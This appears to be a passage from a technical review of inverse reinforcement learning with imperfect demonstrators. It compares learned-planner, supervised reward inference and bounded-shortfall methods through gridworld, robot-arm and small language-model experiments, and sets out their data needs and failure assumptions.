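The researchers simulated six demonstrators without noise, one optimal and five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a Boltzmann-noisy version of each. The table shows how much reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over each group of six.

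| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned together with the rewards | 87% | 86% |
| The same, without the optimal starting point | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the optimal starting point, the network was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves in new gridworlds (72% correct), but its inferred rewards were almost useless.

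Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy as a planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best. With noisy demonstrators, learning the planner from known rewards scored nearly twice as high as using the exact planner.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On the same gridworld benchmark, the method matched or beat the version with known rewards for every type of demonstrator.

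They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. AIRL, GAIL and behaviour cloning made no progress, as expected of methods that treat a gesture as a good attempt at the task.

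The method needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a pick-and-place test with misleading demonstrations, cutting the number of tasks to 80 reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.50.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the best that can be made from the behaviour. The guarantee fails if people behave differently in use than in training, for example by gesturing differently at home than in the laboratory. Training also requires correct reward labels, which are easy to supply when an experimenter sets the task but much harder when the aim is to discover what people want for themselves.

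### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the user sets an upper bound ε on each demonstrator's shortfall, which is how much less reward they earn than the best policy. The method needs no reward labels or model of how people make mistakes. If a candidate reward gives the best policy 0.6 and the demonstrator 0.45, it fits a bound of 0.2 but not 0.1. The method keeps only the rewards that fit every demonstrator's bound, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

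Kim and colleagues prove that this set can narrow to the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but only if the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment and the declared bounds are nearly exact. A constant reward always stays in the set, so the method chooses among the remaining rewards by using a baseline policy known to be worse than the demonstrators. It picks the reward that most separates the demonstrators from that policy.

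In one test, 20 portals offered shortcuts across a 20 × 20 grid, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. With the new method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it stayed at about 0.55 because most demonstrators in the pooled data ignored any given portal.

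In another test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers trained a small language model to score answers. With all five demonstrators, the new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL did so 32% of the time on average across different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than chance.

In this method, the assumption that can be wrong is ε, the bound set for each demonstrator. If the bounds are too loose, many useless rewards remain. If the bound is too strict for even one demonstrator, the method can rule out the true reward, and further demonstrations will not restore it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but judging that performance requires some other evidence of what the demonstrators want.
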